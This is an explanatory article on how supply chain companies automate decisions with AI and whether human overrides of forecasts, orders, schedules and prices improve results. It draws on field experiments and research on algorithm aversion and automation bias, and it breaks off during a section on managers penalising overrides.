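# Human oversight and verification of AI in supply chain decisions

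## Which supply chain decisions are automated, and who is responsible for them?

A supply chain is the network of suppliers, factories, warehouses, carriers and shops through which materials become products and reach customers. Running one takes many small decisions, such as how much milk a shop should order for Tuesday, and a few large ones, such as which factory to buy from. In *Advancing the Mind, Body and Soul of Sentient Operations*, McDaniel (2026) recounts dozens of conversations with executives at two conferences run by Gartner, the research and advisory firm where McDaniel is an analyst. All the executives agreed that AI had been part of their supply chains for at least a decade, often as machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data) inside the forecasting products they buy. More recently, AI systems have also begun to propose, and sometimes carry out, the decisions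 that follow from a forecast, though someone still has to check those decisions and answer for them.

The word output covers whatever an AI system produces for such a decision, and the user is the person who receives the output and acts on it. The main decisions are these:

| Decision | Typical output | Typical user |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Expected sales of a product, by shop and day | Demand planner |
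| Replenishment: ordering stock to replace what customers have bought or will buy | An order quantity | Store manager or buyer |
| Allocation | A division of scarce stock among shops or customers | Supply planner |
| Supplier choice | A ranking or a risk score | Buyer |
| Routing | A route and departure time for a load | Transport planner |
| Work assignment | A shift schedule, or a warehouse worker's next task | Shift manager |
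| Compliance paperwork | A product code for customs, or the record of a supplier check | Customs clerk |

*OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai, Perakis and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject into five layers. It is a joint vision statement from the field of operations management and grew out of a collaboration of 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders. The "intelligence" layer turns data into predictions and recommendations, and "execution" turns those into orders, shipments and schedules. "Strategy" covers slower choices such as network design and sourcing. The "human" layer concerns trust, accountability and skill, and "infrastructure" covers data, computing power and the chips and electricity behind them. The paper's central argument is that a demand forecast is not yet a decision, because how much to order also depends on delivery times, capacity,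 how often the firm is willing to run out and how much risk it will carry. Managers have to settle those things however good the forecast is.

### Three degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, the system proposes a decision, such as an order of 120 units, and nothing happens until a person accepts or changes the number. At the middle degree, the system acts unless its output triggers a rule, such as one that sends any order above a certain value to a buyer. These outputs are called exceptions. At the highest degree, the system acts alone, and people learn what it did from records and results.

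*Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a report from the consultancy BCG (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), describes a consumer products company that works at the middle degree. Its AI adjusts forecasts within preset limits for routine signals such as weather or a competitor's price change, and planners handle the exceptions. Cohen and colleagues expect a similar split in replenishment, with software handling stable, repetitive orders and planners handling exceptions and strategic trade-offs.

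The degree of automation varies by decision, even within one company. A retailer may let software produce every forecast unattended but still require a person to approve every order. McDaniel found that forecasting often runs by itself, while most companies have no autonomous process that acts on the resulting plan. More advanced technology does not always have more authority to act. A decades-old reorder rule can place orders that nobody looks at, while a new language model may only draft suggestions. A system's authority also determines when people can verify its output, which means checking whether it is correct and permitted. A person who approves an order can stop it, but when the system acts alone, people can only test it beforehand or find mistakes afterwards.

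### Who can see what

The user can check the case at hand directly, as when a store manager walks to the shelf or a buyer telephones the supplier. Hosseini Dolatabad, in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, gives the examples of political tension in a supplier's region and local labour problems, which a person may notice long before they appear in any dataset. The user can override an output by changing or rejecting it, but this corrects only one order. It does not fix the cause, so the next order can go wrong in the same way.

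The supply chain manager decides where the company uses AI, which outputs people review and how the company judges the reviewers. The manager can compare shops and suppliers, change a review limit, order a stock count or give reviewers more time. The manager also sets the system's priorities, and an algorithm will not correct a poor one by itself. In Hosseini Dolatabad's example, a fast-fashion firm that puts speed above everything else may end up with fewer unsold garments in its shops but more wasted fabric and half-finished stock at its suppliers.

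Developers, whether a vendor or an in-house team, build, test and maintain the system. They know how it calculates, which data it uses and where it has failed before. Only they can change the model or add a check on incoming data. They seldom know about local conditions, such as a closed road outside one shop.

An authority, such as a customs service or a product safety regulator, enforces the law. It can demand records from many firms, compare them, impose fines and hold goods at a border, but it usually arrives after the event, and most orders never come to its notice. (The EU's AI Act has its own terms, provider and deployer, for roughly the organisation that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it.)

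Some faults are not clearly the responsibility of the user, the manager or the developer. The obvious example is drift, a loss of accuracy after release because the world or the data has changed. The user sees one odd order, the manager sees rising costs that could have many causes, and the developer may have stopped monitoring a system it delivered two years ago. Cohen and colleagues say that "who is accountable when recommendations drift" is often a harder question than whether a firm can deploy the system at all.

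### One order, worked through

Suppose a shop sells about 40 units of a product a day. Its system orders enough for four days, adds a safety stock of 30 units in case sales run high, and subtracts what the shop already has or has coming. The records show 50 units on hand and 20 on order:

40 × 4 + 30 − 50 − 20 = 120

Specialists call this an order-up-to rule because each order brings stock plus incoming goods up to a target, here 190 units. Cohen and colleagues say inventory practice relies heavily on such rules. They see the strongest case for learning-based methods where constraints are complex or conditions keep changing.

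Suppose the record shows 50 units but the shelf holds only 10. The other 40 were stolen or broken, or never existed because someone recorded a delivery twice. The right order is 40 × 4 + 30 − 10 − 20 = 160, but the system still orders 120. The shop then has 150 units in total to meet expected sales of 160, so it has no safety stock and is 10 units short even if sales match the forecast. When the 10 real units sell, the record still shows 40, but the shelf is empty and sales stop. A system that treats sales as demand may then lower its forecast and order even less.

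The user, the manager and the developer could each have caught this, but the authority had no reason to look. The user could have checked the shelf, which takes a minute for one product but is impractical for twenty thousand. The manager could have paid staff to count stock regularly. The developer could have built a data check that flags any product that has plenty of recorded stock and usually sells quickly but has had no sales today. That check costs little per product once it is built, but it flags the problem only after the shelf is empty.

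An exception rule for large orders might have made matters worse, because the wrong order was too small. If the manager had told the system to send every order above 150 units to a buyer, the wrong order of 120 would have gone straight through, and the correct order of 160 would have waited for approval.

Better forecasting would not have helped either. Cohen and colleagues point out that it hardly matters whether predicted demand is 63.5 or 65.3 units when the product ships in cases of 24. The missing 40 units, by contrast, are more than a case and a half. They also observe that much of the physical state of a supply chain is not reliably recorded in the data, and that an automated system can act only on what has been measured. A more capable model would still have this limit.

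Garro and colleagues describe the same fault on a larger scale at a medical technology company. Its planning software overstated how much the company needed to make, even when the demand figures going in were accurate. The system's delivery times, capacity limits and inventory netting (the subtraction of existing stock in the sum above) did not match actual operations, so planners overrode the plans by hand. The company then corrected the settings, checked its forecasts and tightened its planning process, and within months the demand signal fell by about $100 million with no loss of service. The account comes from a consultancy that sells this kind of help, but it fits the small example well because users had been correcting outputs one at a time when the cause was in settings that only managers and developers could fix.

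Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the shop's error, since 120 is the correct answer to the sum. The user also needed interpretation, which is working out what an output means, what it assumes and whether it fits the case. Someone who knows that the 120 assumes 50 units are on the shelf knows to check the shelf. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) argue that most supply chains still need people for this, because the data sit in separate systems and somebody has to interpret an output before acting across them. They present AI agents as the remedy, and Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software.

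Performance and compliance are also separate. Performance is how well outputs serve the firm's aims, such as full shelves and low waste, and compliance is whether they meet the law. The order for 120 units performed badly but broke no law. An order for exactly 160 units from a supplier whose goods the customs service has banned would be the right size to fill the shelf, but it would be illegal and an inspector could stop the delivery.

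### The bullwhip effect

An order can also cause trouble when every record is right. The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings as demand information passes from shops up to factories. The same shop might order every day, with a system that uses the latest day's sales as its forecast. While sales stay at 40, it orders 40, and so does its wholesaler. One day sales rise 10%, to 44. The target climbs from 190 to 206 (44 × 4 + 30), so the shop orders 44 units to replace what it sold and 16 more to reach the new target, 60 in all. The wholesaler, following the same rule, treats 60 as the new level of demand, raises its own target from 190 to 270 and orders 140 from the factory. The next day the shop orders 44, the wholesaler has too much stock and the factory receives no order. Real systems smooth their forecasts and swing less wildly, but the mechanism is the same, and no user looking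 at a single order would see anything wrong with it. Cohen and colleagues, who cite 1997 work on the effect by Lee and colleagues, see it in the supply of AI chips, where orders jump, factories need about six months to deliver and new capacity may arrive after the surge has passed. They add that pricing software that overreacts can make the swings larger.

### How far companies let AI decide alone

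Most figures on automated supply chain decisions come from companies that sell planning software or advice. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Surveys of supply chain leaders give much higher figures. In one by the research firm IDC, only 2% of more than 2,000 respondents reported no AI capabilities. The planning software vendor Kinaxis sponsored that study and publicised it in August 2026. The samples differ, since Eurostat counts firms across the economy, and respondents may also have defined AI differently.

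Far fewer companies let the software decide. In the IDC survey, 6% described their supply chains as autonomous at scale. A study of warehouses by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory and Mecalux, a vendor of warehouse systems, had nearly 2,000 respondents in 21 countries. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational...* (2026) gives the study's figures for the share of AI agent applications that act without human approval: 51% for inventory movements, 42% for data corrections, 22% for commitments to customers and 12% for financial decisions. The most common arrangement was "human-on-the-loop", in which the AI works within limits while employees watch and can step in.

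The 51% and 6% figures are compatible because the first is a share of applications already in use, each covering a narrow task, while the second is a share of respondents describing a whole supply chain. The order of the warehouse figures also makes sense, because a worker can move a misplaced pallet back, but a payment or a promise to a customer is harder to undo.

Other evidence points to modest autonomy in planning. Supply chain chiefs told McDaniel that "very little" of their work was autonomous. In a late 2025 BCG survey of more than 180 planning leaders, 7% named AI agents or generative AI among the technologies that had brought them most value, while 74% named dashboards and reporting. Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior leaders in November 2025 and found that 17% were redesigning their processes around AI at once, while the other 83% were adding it case by case or scaling it gradually.

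The *RELEX Report* (2026), a survey of 514 leaders by the planning software vendor RELEX Solutions, found that 54% preferred AI to recommend and people to decide, while 10% said they would trust AI to make fully independent decisions. Three months later, the company's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) described the same 10% as already trusting AI with critical decisions without human review. The original question was about willingness, so the figure doesn't show how many companies let AI make such decisions.

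Companies plan far more supply chain autonomy than they have now. The consultancy KPMG (2026) found that 78% of 462 leaders at large US companies plan at least a moderate level by 2027. In the IDC survey, 41% expected autonomy at scale to be their core operating model within one to two years, which would be a sevenfold rise. Gartner (2026) predicts that 60% of supply chain disruptions will be resolved without human intervention by 2031.

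Oversight has not kept up with those ambitions. Only 12% of IDC's respondents said that governance of AI planning was fully embedded in their operations, and 67% said that accountability for AI-driven outcomes would need the most change. In the warehouse study, companies that actively enforce comprehensive rules for AI reported significant, documented gains for 46% of their agent applications, compared with 23% at other companies. The difference remained after controls for industry, region, budget and stage of deployment. It may still reflect good management in general, since a company that enforces its rules is also more likely to document its results.

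## Do planners improve the system's output when they change it?

In the RELEX survey, 54% of leaders wanted AI to recommend and people to decide. This arrangement is worthwhile only if people's changes improve outputs on average, or if the company can tell good changes from bad ones. Researchers have tested this in shops, warehouses and planning departments since at least 2010, and their results differ widely. Overrides cut profit by 5.77% in one experiment on stocking car parts and raised it by 4.92% in another.

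### How to measure the value of an override

A company can find out only if its software keeps the system's original output instead of overwriting it. The company can then compare the error or cost of the original with that of the changed version. Suppose a system forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 130, and customers want 120. The system's forecast was off by 20 units and the planner's by 10, so the change removed 10 units of error. Forecasters call the average of such differences forecast value added.

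A planner's change can make an order less accurate and still save money. Suppose each unit the shop runs short costs $5 in lost profit and each unit left over costs $1. If the system orders 100 units and customers want 120, the shortage costs $100. A planner who raised the order to 145 would miss demand by 25 units instead of 20, but the leftover stock would cost only $25.

Overrides are easiest to evaluate for forecasts, because later sales show the error in both the system's forecast and the planner's, as long as the shop did not run out of stock. With an order or a price, only one version takes effect, and nobody sees what the other would have earned. Comparing products where planners overrode the system with products where they did not does not solve the problem, because planners may choose to override the difficult ones. In the strongest studies, the company ignores overrides for a random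 set of shops or products and follows them for the rest.

Overrides can make forecasts worse on average even when the planner is usually right about the direction. Suppose the system is always 20 units out, as often too high as too low, and a planner moves each forecast by 10 units. If the planner picks the right direction, the error falls to 10; otherwise it rises to 30. Analysts often score forecasts by squared error, which counts large misses more heavily. The original forecast then scores 400, a good change scores 100 and a bad one scores 900, so the planner has to be right 62.5% of the time to break even.

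Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in the *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* (2025), give the general condition. If ε is the system's error and η is the person's change, the variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The change therefore reduces the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). That is, people's changes must tend to go in the opposite direction from the system's errors, strongly enough to outweigh the variation they add. Someone with useful knowledge can still fail to reduce the variance if they apply it clumsily.

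The appendix also separates variance from bias. If a forecast is always 5% too high, a planner who always cuts it by 5% will improve it without any private information, meaning relevant facts missing from the system's data. A developer could make the same correction once for every product. Better accuracy therefore doesn't prove that planners have private information.

The best general explanation is still that overrides help when planners have information the system lacks. Overrides tend to hurt when planners act out of habit, respond to incentives that differ from the company's, or make changes for no consistent reason. The field studies mostly fit this account, though a few complicate it.

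### Changes to demand forecasts

In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) compared adjusted forecasts with the originals in six datasets from several industries. The changes improved accuracy only about half the time, which random changes might also do. The average effect also depends on how large the good and bad changes are.

Whether a planner's change helps seems to depend on both its size and its direction, but size alone is not a safe guide. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites 2009 work by Fildes and colleagues in which deviations helped only when they were large, and a 2016 study by Tan and Staats in which only small deviations helped. The 2009 result may arise because planners need a definite reason to make a large change, such as the loss of a customer, while a small one may be little more than tinkering.

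*Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found that downward changes typically improved forecasts, particularly when the changes were large. It found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or told them little. Some of the gains from large cuts may therefore have come from correcting forecasts that ran too high, rather than from using that extra information. A statistical procedure that removed bias from the adjusted forecasts also improved them, which suggests that the planners' errors were partly predictable.

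Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied a machine learning system that forecast demand for about 1,888 products. A multinational consumer goods maker ran it with one of China's largest online retailers. The study compared three arrangements, in which people only designed and trained the system, stepped in at the main stages of each forecast, or took part at every stage. People added most when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high.

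The finding on uncertainty seems to conflict with the private information account, since human knowledge might be expected to matter most in an uncertain market. Both may hold if uncertainty gives planners who know why demand is about to move more chance to improve the output, but gives everyone else more random movement to react to. With a short horizon, there is little time to learn anything new. This is only a possible reading. The study compared products matched on turnover, price, segment and category, so unmeasured differences could have affected the result. It also measured accuracy, not profit.

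### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports a trial at a retailer of replacement car parts. An AI tool used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag underperforming products for removal from the shelves. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

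Stores that followed the buyers' overrides were 5.77% less profitable. The loss came from products whose sales had levelled off or were declining, which made up the vast majority of the range. For products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%.

New products have little or no sales history, so the tool had little to work with, but buyers could learn about them from manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its replacement parts and buy them directly from manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are failing. Interviews showed that buyers often talked to these manufacturers. Kesavan and Kushwaha theorize that these conversations explain the gain. Their theory is plausible, and it also explains why the advantage disappeared once a part had a sales record.

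In the later experiment, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), merchants at a chain selling car parts could instead adjust the demand forecast, which an inventory algorithm then used to calculate the stock. Across 17,476 products and 24 merchants, profit was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast error but removed 4,130 by offsetting the system's errors, so the variance fell by about 1,768.

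Again, people were most useful for new products. When merchants could change the system's output, average squared error was about 61% lower on new products but hardly changed on established ones. New products made up only 3% of the range, however, and profit also rose on established products with high margins. Kesavan and colleagues ranked all the products by the gross margin each had earned the year before. The top tenth accounted for about two thirds of the total profit gain, and the top fifth for 97%. Between the 10th and 40th percentiles, the merchants' changes slightly reduced profit.

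Merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of established products with low margins and 82% of those with high margins. Kesavan and colleagues use margin as a measure of motivation because they expect merchants to take more care when more money is at stake. If so, merchants must have private information and also make the effort to use it well. Changes to forecasts for large suppliers' products brought more profit than changes for small suppliers' products, even though forecast error on the large suppliers' products did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so a company that judged its merchants on accuracy alone would have missed that benefit.

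The two experiments probably had opposite results partly because people intervened at different stages. In the earlier one, buyers overruled the final decision to drop a product, while in the later one, merchants supplied their view of demand and left the rest of the calculation to software. The products and algorithms also differed, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

A third study of car parts shows how incentives can make overrides worse. Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole analysed stocking decisions in one product category at a parts retailer (*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, FM magazine). A model recommended which products each store should carry, and managers overrode it about 48% of the time. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode it when they probably should not have, so by this estimate roughly four in five overrides were mistakes.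 In another 10% or so, they left a recommendation alone when they might have improved it.

Managers did better with new products and with products whose demand was volatile. The finding on volatility is hard to reconcile with that of Revilla and colleagues, though one study concerned how much of a product would sell and the other whether a store should carry it.

Managers did worse when the store belonged to an independent owner. These owners worried about cash and, according to the managers, saw the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they removed a recommended product 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent stores. Many of the products they removed for independent stores would probably have sold. The managers knew what the owners wanted, which the model did not include, but acting on that knowledge made the stocking decisions worse.

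### Orders, schedules and packing

Van Donselaar and colleagues, in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), studied 19,417 item-store combinations in five shops of a supermarket chain. Store managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. If the system advised an order for Saturday, a manager might place it on Thursday. Managers took into account the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the automated system ignored. The size of a case relative to daily sales, the shelf space and the uncertainty of demand helped to explain when they changed an order. The managers also seemed to see chances to sell more by keeping shelves better stocked.

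The developers learned from these overrides what the system was missing. Van Donselaar and colleagues built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied them automatically. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. Once software includes handling costs, managers no longer need to correct for them order by order. The evidence that managers improved on the system comes from statistical patterns in past orders at only five stores, so it is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

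Xu's field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, was less favorable to planners. Store managers often delayed when the system recommended ordering and rushed to order when it recommended waiting. When they did follow a recommendation to order, they tended to inflate the quantity. They complied least when the algorithm was most precise and most when it was least precise, the reverse of what would help, which Xu calls the compliance trap. Xu thinks managers probably rely on the system when demand is hard to forecast and trust their own judgment when the task looks easy. But steady demand is also easy for the algorithm to forecast, and managers' private information adds the least in those cases.

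Human changes are more promising in work scheduling, because the software lacks much of the information that matters about a team. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo examined these changes in a working paper, *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2022), which Kwon and colleagues have followed with further studies. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, by Cohen and colleagues, summarises the later studies, which found that store managers frequently override algorithmic schedules and that these overrides are associated with higher labour productivity. The managers know about local conditions and what individual employees can do, which is especially useful for new hires, who have little data on record.

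Many of the managers' final schedules also break the recorded limits on when employees can work, perhaps because a manager knows that an employee listed as unavailable on Fridays will work if asked. The employee may be willing, but may also feel unable to refuse, and a measure of labour productivity would count both cases as improvements. The link between overrides and productivity is also a correlation, and better managers may override more often and run more productive shops for other reasons.

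A current dispute at Amazon involves similar knowledge. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report that managers were overriding or disabling software that rechecks staffing every few minutes and moves workers between areas. Managers complained that it recommended staff cuts in response to brief lulls, and one questioned whether it accounted for some workers being physically better suited to a task than others. Internal documents described strict enforcement as the goal for 2026. Amazon disputed the story and said it was piloting the tools at a few US sites to inform managers, not to replace their judgement. The article does not compare results with and without the overrides, so it cannot show whether they helped.

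In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found both good and bad reasons for overrides in the same job. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Packers deviated on 5.8% of packages. Some had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others found the instructions hard to carry out exactly, or preferred not to. Overall, the deviations slowed packing. In a summary, the researcher Christina Imdahl says that packing time rose by 50% and that about three quarters of the switches were to a larger box.

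Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to predict which packages a worker was likely to move to a larger box and adjust the instruction in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the packages' average packing time fell by 4.5%. The experiment shows the value of anticipating overrides, but it did not test what would happen if Alibaba banned them.

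### Price cuts at Zara and Zalando

At the fashion retailer Zara, country managers set the price cuts during end-of-season sales. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended prices to maximize revenue, and a pilot in two countries raised sale revenue by 5.8%. Zara then gradually introduced the software elsewhere but left the final decision to the managers. Because their pay rose with revenue, the company expected them to follow the recommendations.

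Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in Zara's winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the software's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. When managers deviated, they usually set lower prices. The median price cut was zero in the software's recommendations and 19.9% in the managers' decisions.

The managers were still using an old rule of cutting a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. Suppose a shop has 1,000 coats, sells 100 a week at €50 and has six weeks left. At that price it takes in €30,000 and has 400 coats left over. The old rule calls for a price cut, but if the shop cuts the price to €25 and sells every coat, it brings in €5,000 less. In the data, the longer the stock would last, the more often managers deviated from the advice and the larger their deviations were.

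The managers were paid in a way that gave them a reason to follow the software, so their overrides look more like habit than a conflict of incentives. Zara later added its revenue measure to the screen, which made no significant difference. When it also showed each manager's own figure from the previous year, compliance in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with company-owned shops. Revenue improved over the same period, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not measure what each override gained or lost. The evidence that the recommendations were better comes mainly from the 2008 pilot, and some overrides may have been right.

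*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested overrides directly at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four authors worked. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion closely, can deepen it but must apply the same discount in every country.

The researchers ran two randomised experiments in which Zalando blocked some of these changes. Before each one, they scored the managers' changes by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price. One experiment covered only changes that scored in the bottom half, while the other covered the whole range. The table shows what happened to products when Zalando blocked a discount that a manager had proposed.

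| | Only low-ranked changes blocked | All changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Size of experiment | About 32,900 products, 12 countries | About 650,000 products, 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No statistically significant change |

The 237% gain probably looks so large partly because the starting profit was small, but it still shows that many of the low-ranked discounts were costly. Blocking every change brought no clear gain because some changes in the category were good. In the experiment on the whole range, blocking changes in the better half of the ranking reduced profit, while blocking those in the worse half raised it, though not by a statistically significant amount.

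The managers' knowledge of trends and their uniform discounts had opposite effects, which fits the private information account well. Zalando's ranking also makes it possible to screen human changes before they take effect, instead of accepting or rejecting them all. The profit figures warrant caution because fashion retailers cut prices to clear stock before it goes out of season, and a two-week experiment cannot show what the unsold clothes would cost later.

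### Using what people know without accepting every change

People often fail to distinguish cases where they have useful information from cases where they don't. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes laboratory work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which participants tended to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. As a result, they stuck too closely to the algorithm when they had valuable information and strayed too far from it when they had none. This would explain how a company with well-informed planners can still lose money on their overrides.

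Some methods collect people's knowledge but leave the final number to software. The same introduction describes a technique by Flicker (2025) that asks managers for a forecast, corrects it for known biases and calculates the order. In eight experiments, the technique outperformed both the managers' own orders and the algorithms it was tested against. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* combined a laboratory experiment with a field study of Human-Guided Learning, in which an algorithm uses people's judgements as it trains its model. This produced more accurate forecasts than letting people adjust the finished forecast. Both methods resemble the more successful car parts experiment, in which merchants adjusted the forecast and the algorithm set the stock.

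### Do the results hold for newer AI?

Most of the systems in these studies are older than current AI. Zara's data end in 2013, and the supermarket study appeared in 2010. The car parts experiment was published in 2025, but submissions to its special issue closed in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched, so it very likely tested an earlier kind of software. Revilla and colleagues studied machine learning forecasts, but none of these studies measured the value of overriding a language model or an AI agent.

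*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent evidence. It combines two laboratory experiments with an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. Planners lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low under both systems, but they reacted more strongly to errors from AI. They also made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. The published summary describes how planners behaved but includes no finding on whether their changes made the forecasts better.

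Smaller changes are a sensible response to a better system. Suppose the system's typical error falls from 20 units to 12 and the planner keeps moving each forecast by 10. A change in the right direction leaves an error of 2, and one in the wrong direction leaves 22. To break even on squared error, the planner has to choose the right direction about 71% of the time, up from 62.5% when the typical error was 20. With changes of only 5 units, the planner has to be right about 60% of the time.

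Routine changes are therefore harder to justify when AI is more accurate, but planners' private information still has value. A model trained on every past sale cannot account for a supplier's strike if the news isn't in its data. McKinley and colleagues advise planners to step in only when they know of a special event like this that is missing from the system. Newer systems can process emails and news reports, so they may have some of the information that only planners used to have, and companies will need to compare the original and changed outputs again each time they replace a model.

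## Why do reviewers accept wrong outputs and reject right ones?

In Xu's trial of automatic replenishment, store managers ignored the system most when it was precise and followed it most when it was imprecise. Psychologists call the first mistake algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They call the second automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

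Reviewers may accept wrong outputs or reject right ones because they misjudge the system, pay too little attention, want to protect a bonus, or never see the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief. Researchers have studied all of these causes, but mostly with students, pilots, recruiters and office managers, so applying the results to supply chain planners and buyers is largely inference.

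### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran the experiments that gave the tendency its name. Participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Participants who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. People also lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

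Almost every demand forecast is off by some amount, so planners regularly see the software make mistakes. If they judge those mistakes more harshly than a person's, they may come to prefer a less accurate human forecast. For example, a planner whose own forecasts are off by 20 units on average might still prefer them to a system's forecasts that are off by 12.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A company might therefore let planners make small changes that do little for accuracy, because planners who can't make any may reject the system altogether.

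Reviewers' own experience and their colleagues' behaviour also affect whether they accept advice. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field study by Liu and colleagues (2023) of ride-sharing drivers who received advice on where to wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow it when it conflicted with their own experience of a place at that time of day, or with what other drivers were doing. Similarly, a store manager may be less likely to follow an order recommendation that conflicts with their memory of last year's bank holiday. That memory may be useful, or it may reflect one unusual weekend.

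Some people are averse to AI before they have seen it make a mistake. The same introduction describes *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2024), a randomised experiment in which more than 11,000 truck drivers dealt with a logistics dispatcher's voice chatbot. Drivers engaged less when the company disclosed that they were talking to a chatbot. This drop was smaller when the chatbot used interjections and filler words, as a person would. The experiment took place in a working logistics business, but it measured engagement and did not test whether drivers could tell good advice from bad.

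### Automation bias

The founding experiment on automation bias used a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers flew with a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that the volunteers without the aid outperformed those with it.

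The aided volunteers made two kinds of error. They missed events that the aid did not report (errors of omission), and they followed wrong recommendations when their instruments showed otherwise (errors of commission). In a supply chain, a buyer makes an error of omission by overlooking a product with a false stock record because the exception list did not include it. A buyer makes an error of commission by approving an order to a supplier despite an email saying that the supplier's factory has closed.

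*Automation*, a report on a related experiment, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. It concluded that the aid caused the omissions, since people missed fewer of those events when they had to watch for them unaided. General laziness would not explain that difference. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether people do better overall with an aid therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious each failure is.

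Better systems can make the attention problem worse. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything will be right just as often and will rarely see a reason to look harder. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, studied recruiters who worked with AI of different quality. Those with low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI may perform best together when the AI is of lower quality, depending on people's effort, learning and skill. This is a poor reason to buy a bad forecasting system, since many outputs get no human review, but a company cannot assume that a more accurate model will improve the reviewed decisions by the same amount.

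The experiments suggest when to expect aversion and when to expect automation bias. A demand planner who makes their own forecast has an alternative to the system's number and regularly sees the system's errors, which favours aversion. A clerk who clears 200 exceptions in a shift has no alternative answer and seldom hears about mistakes, which favours automation bias. The same person can show both in a day. This division is only a rough guide, because Xu's store managers deviated most in the easy cases, where there were the fewest system errors for them to see.

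### When managers punish overrides

A reviewer may accept an output they know is probably wrong because accepting it is safer for them. Hossein Nikpayam, Mirko Kremer and Francis de Véricourt studied this in a laboratory. According to theHRDIRECTOR's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, decision-makers received an AI recommendation and could follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then paid them a bonus. Some managers saw all the recommendations, some saw only one and some saw none.

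Managers paid lower bonuses to decision-makers who departed from the AI's advice, even when the departure was justified and led to a better outcome. Decision-makers then relied too much on the AI and neglected their own knowledge.

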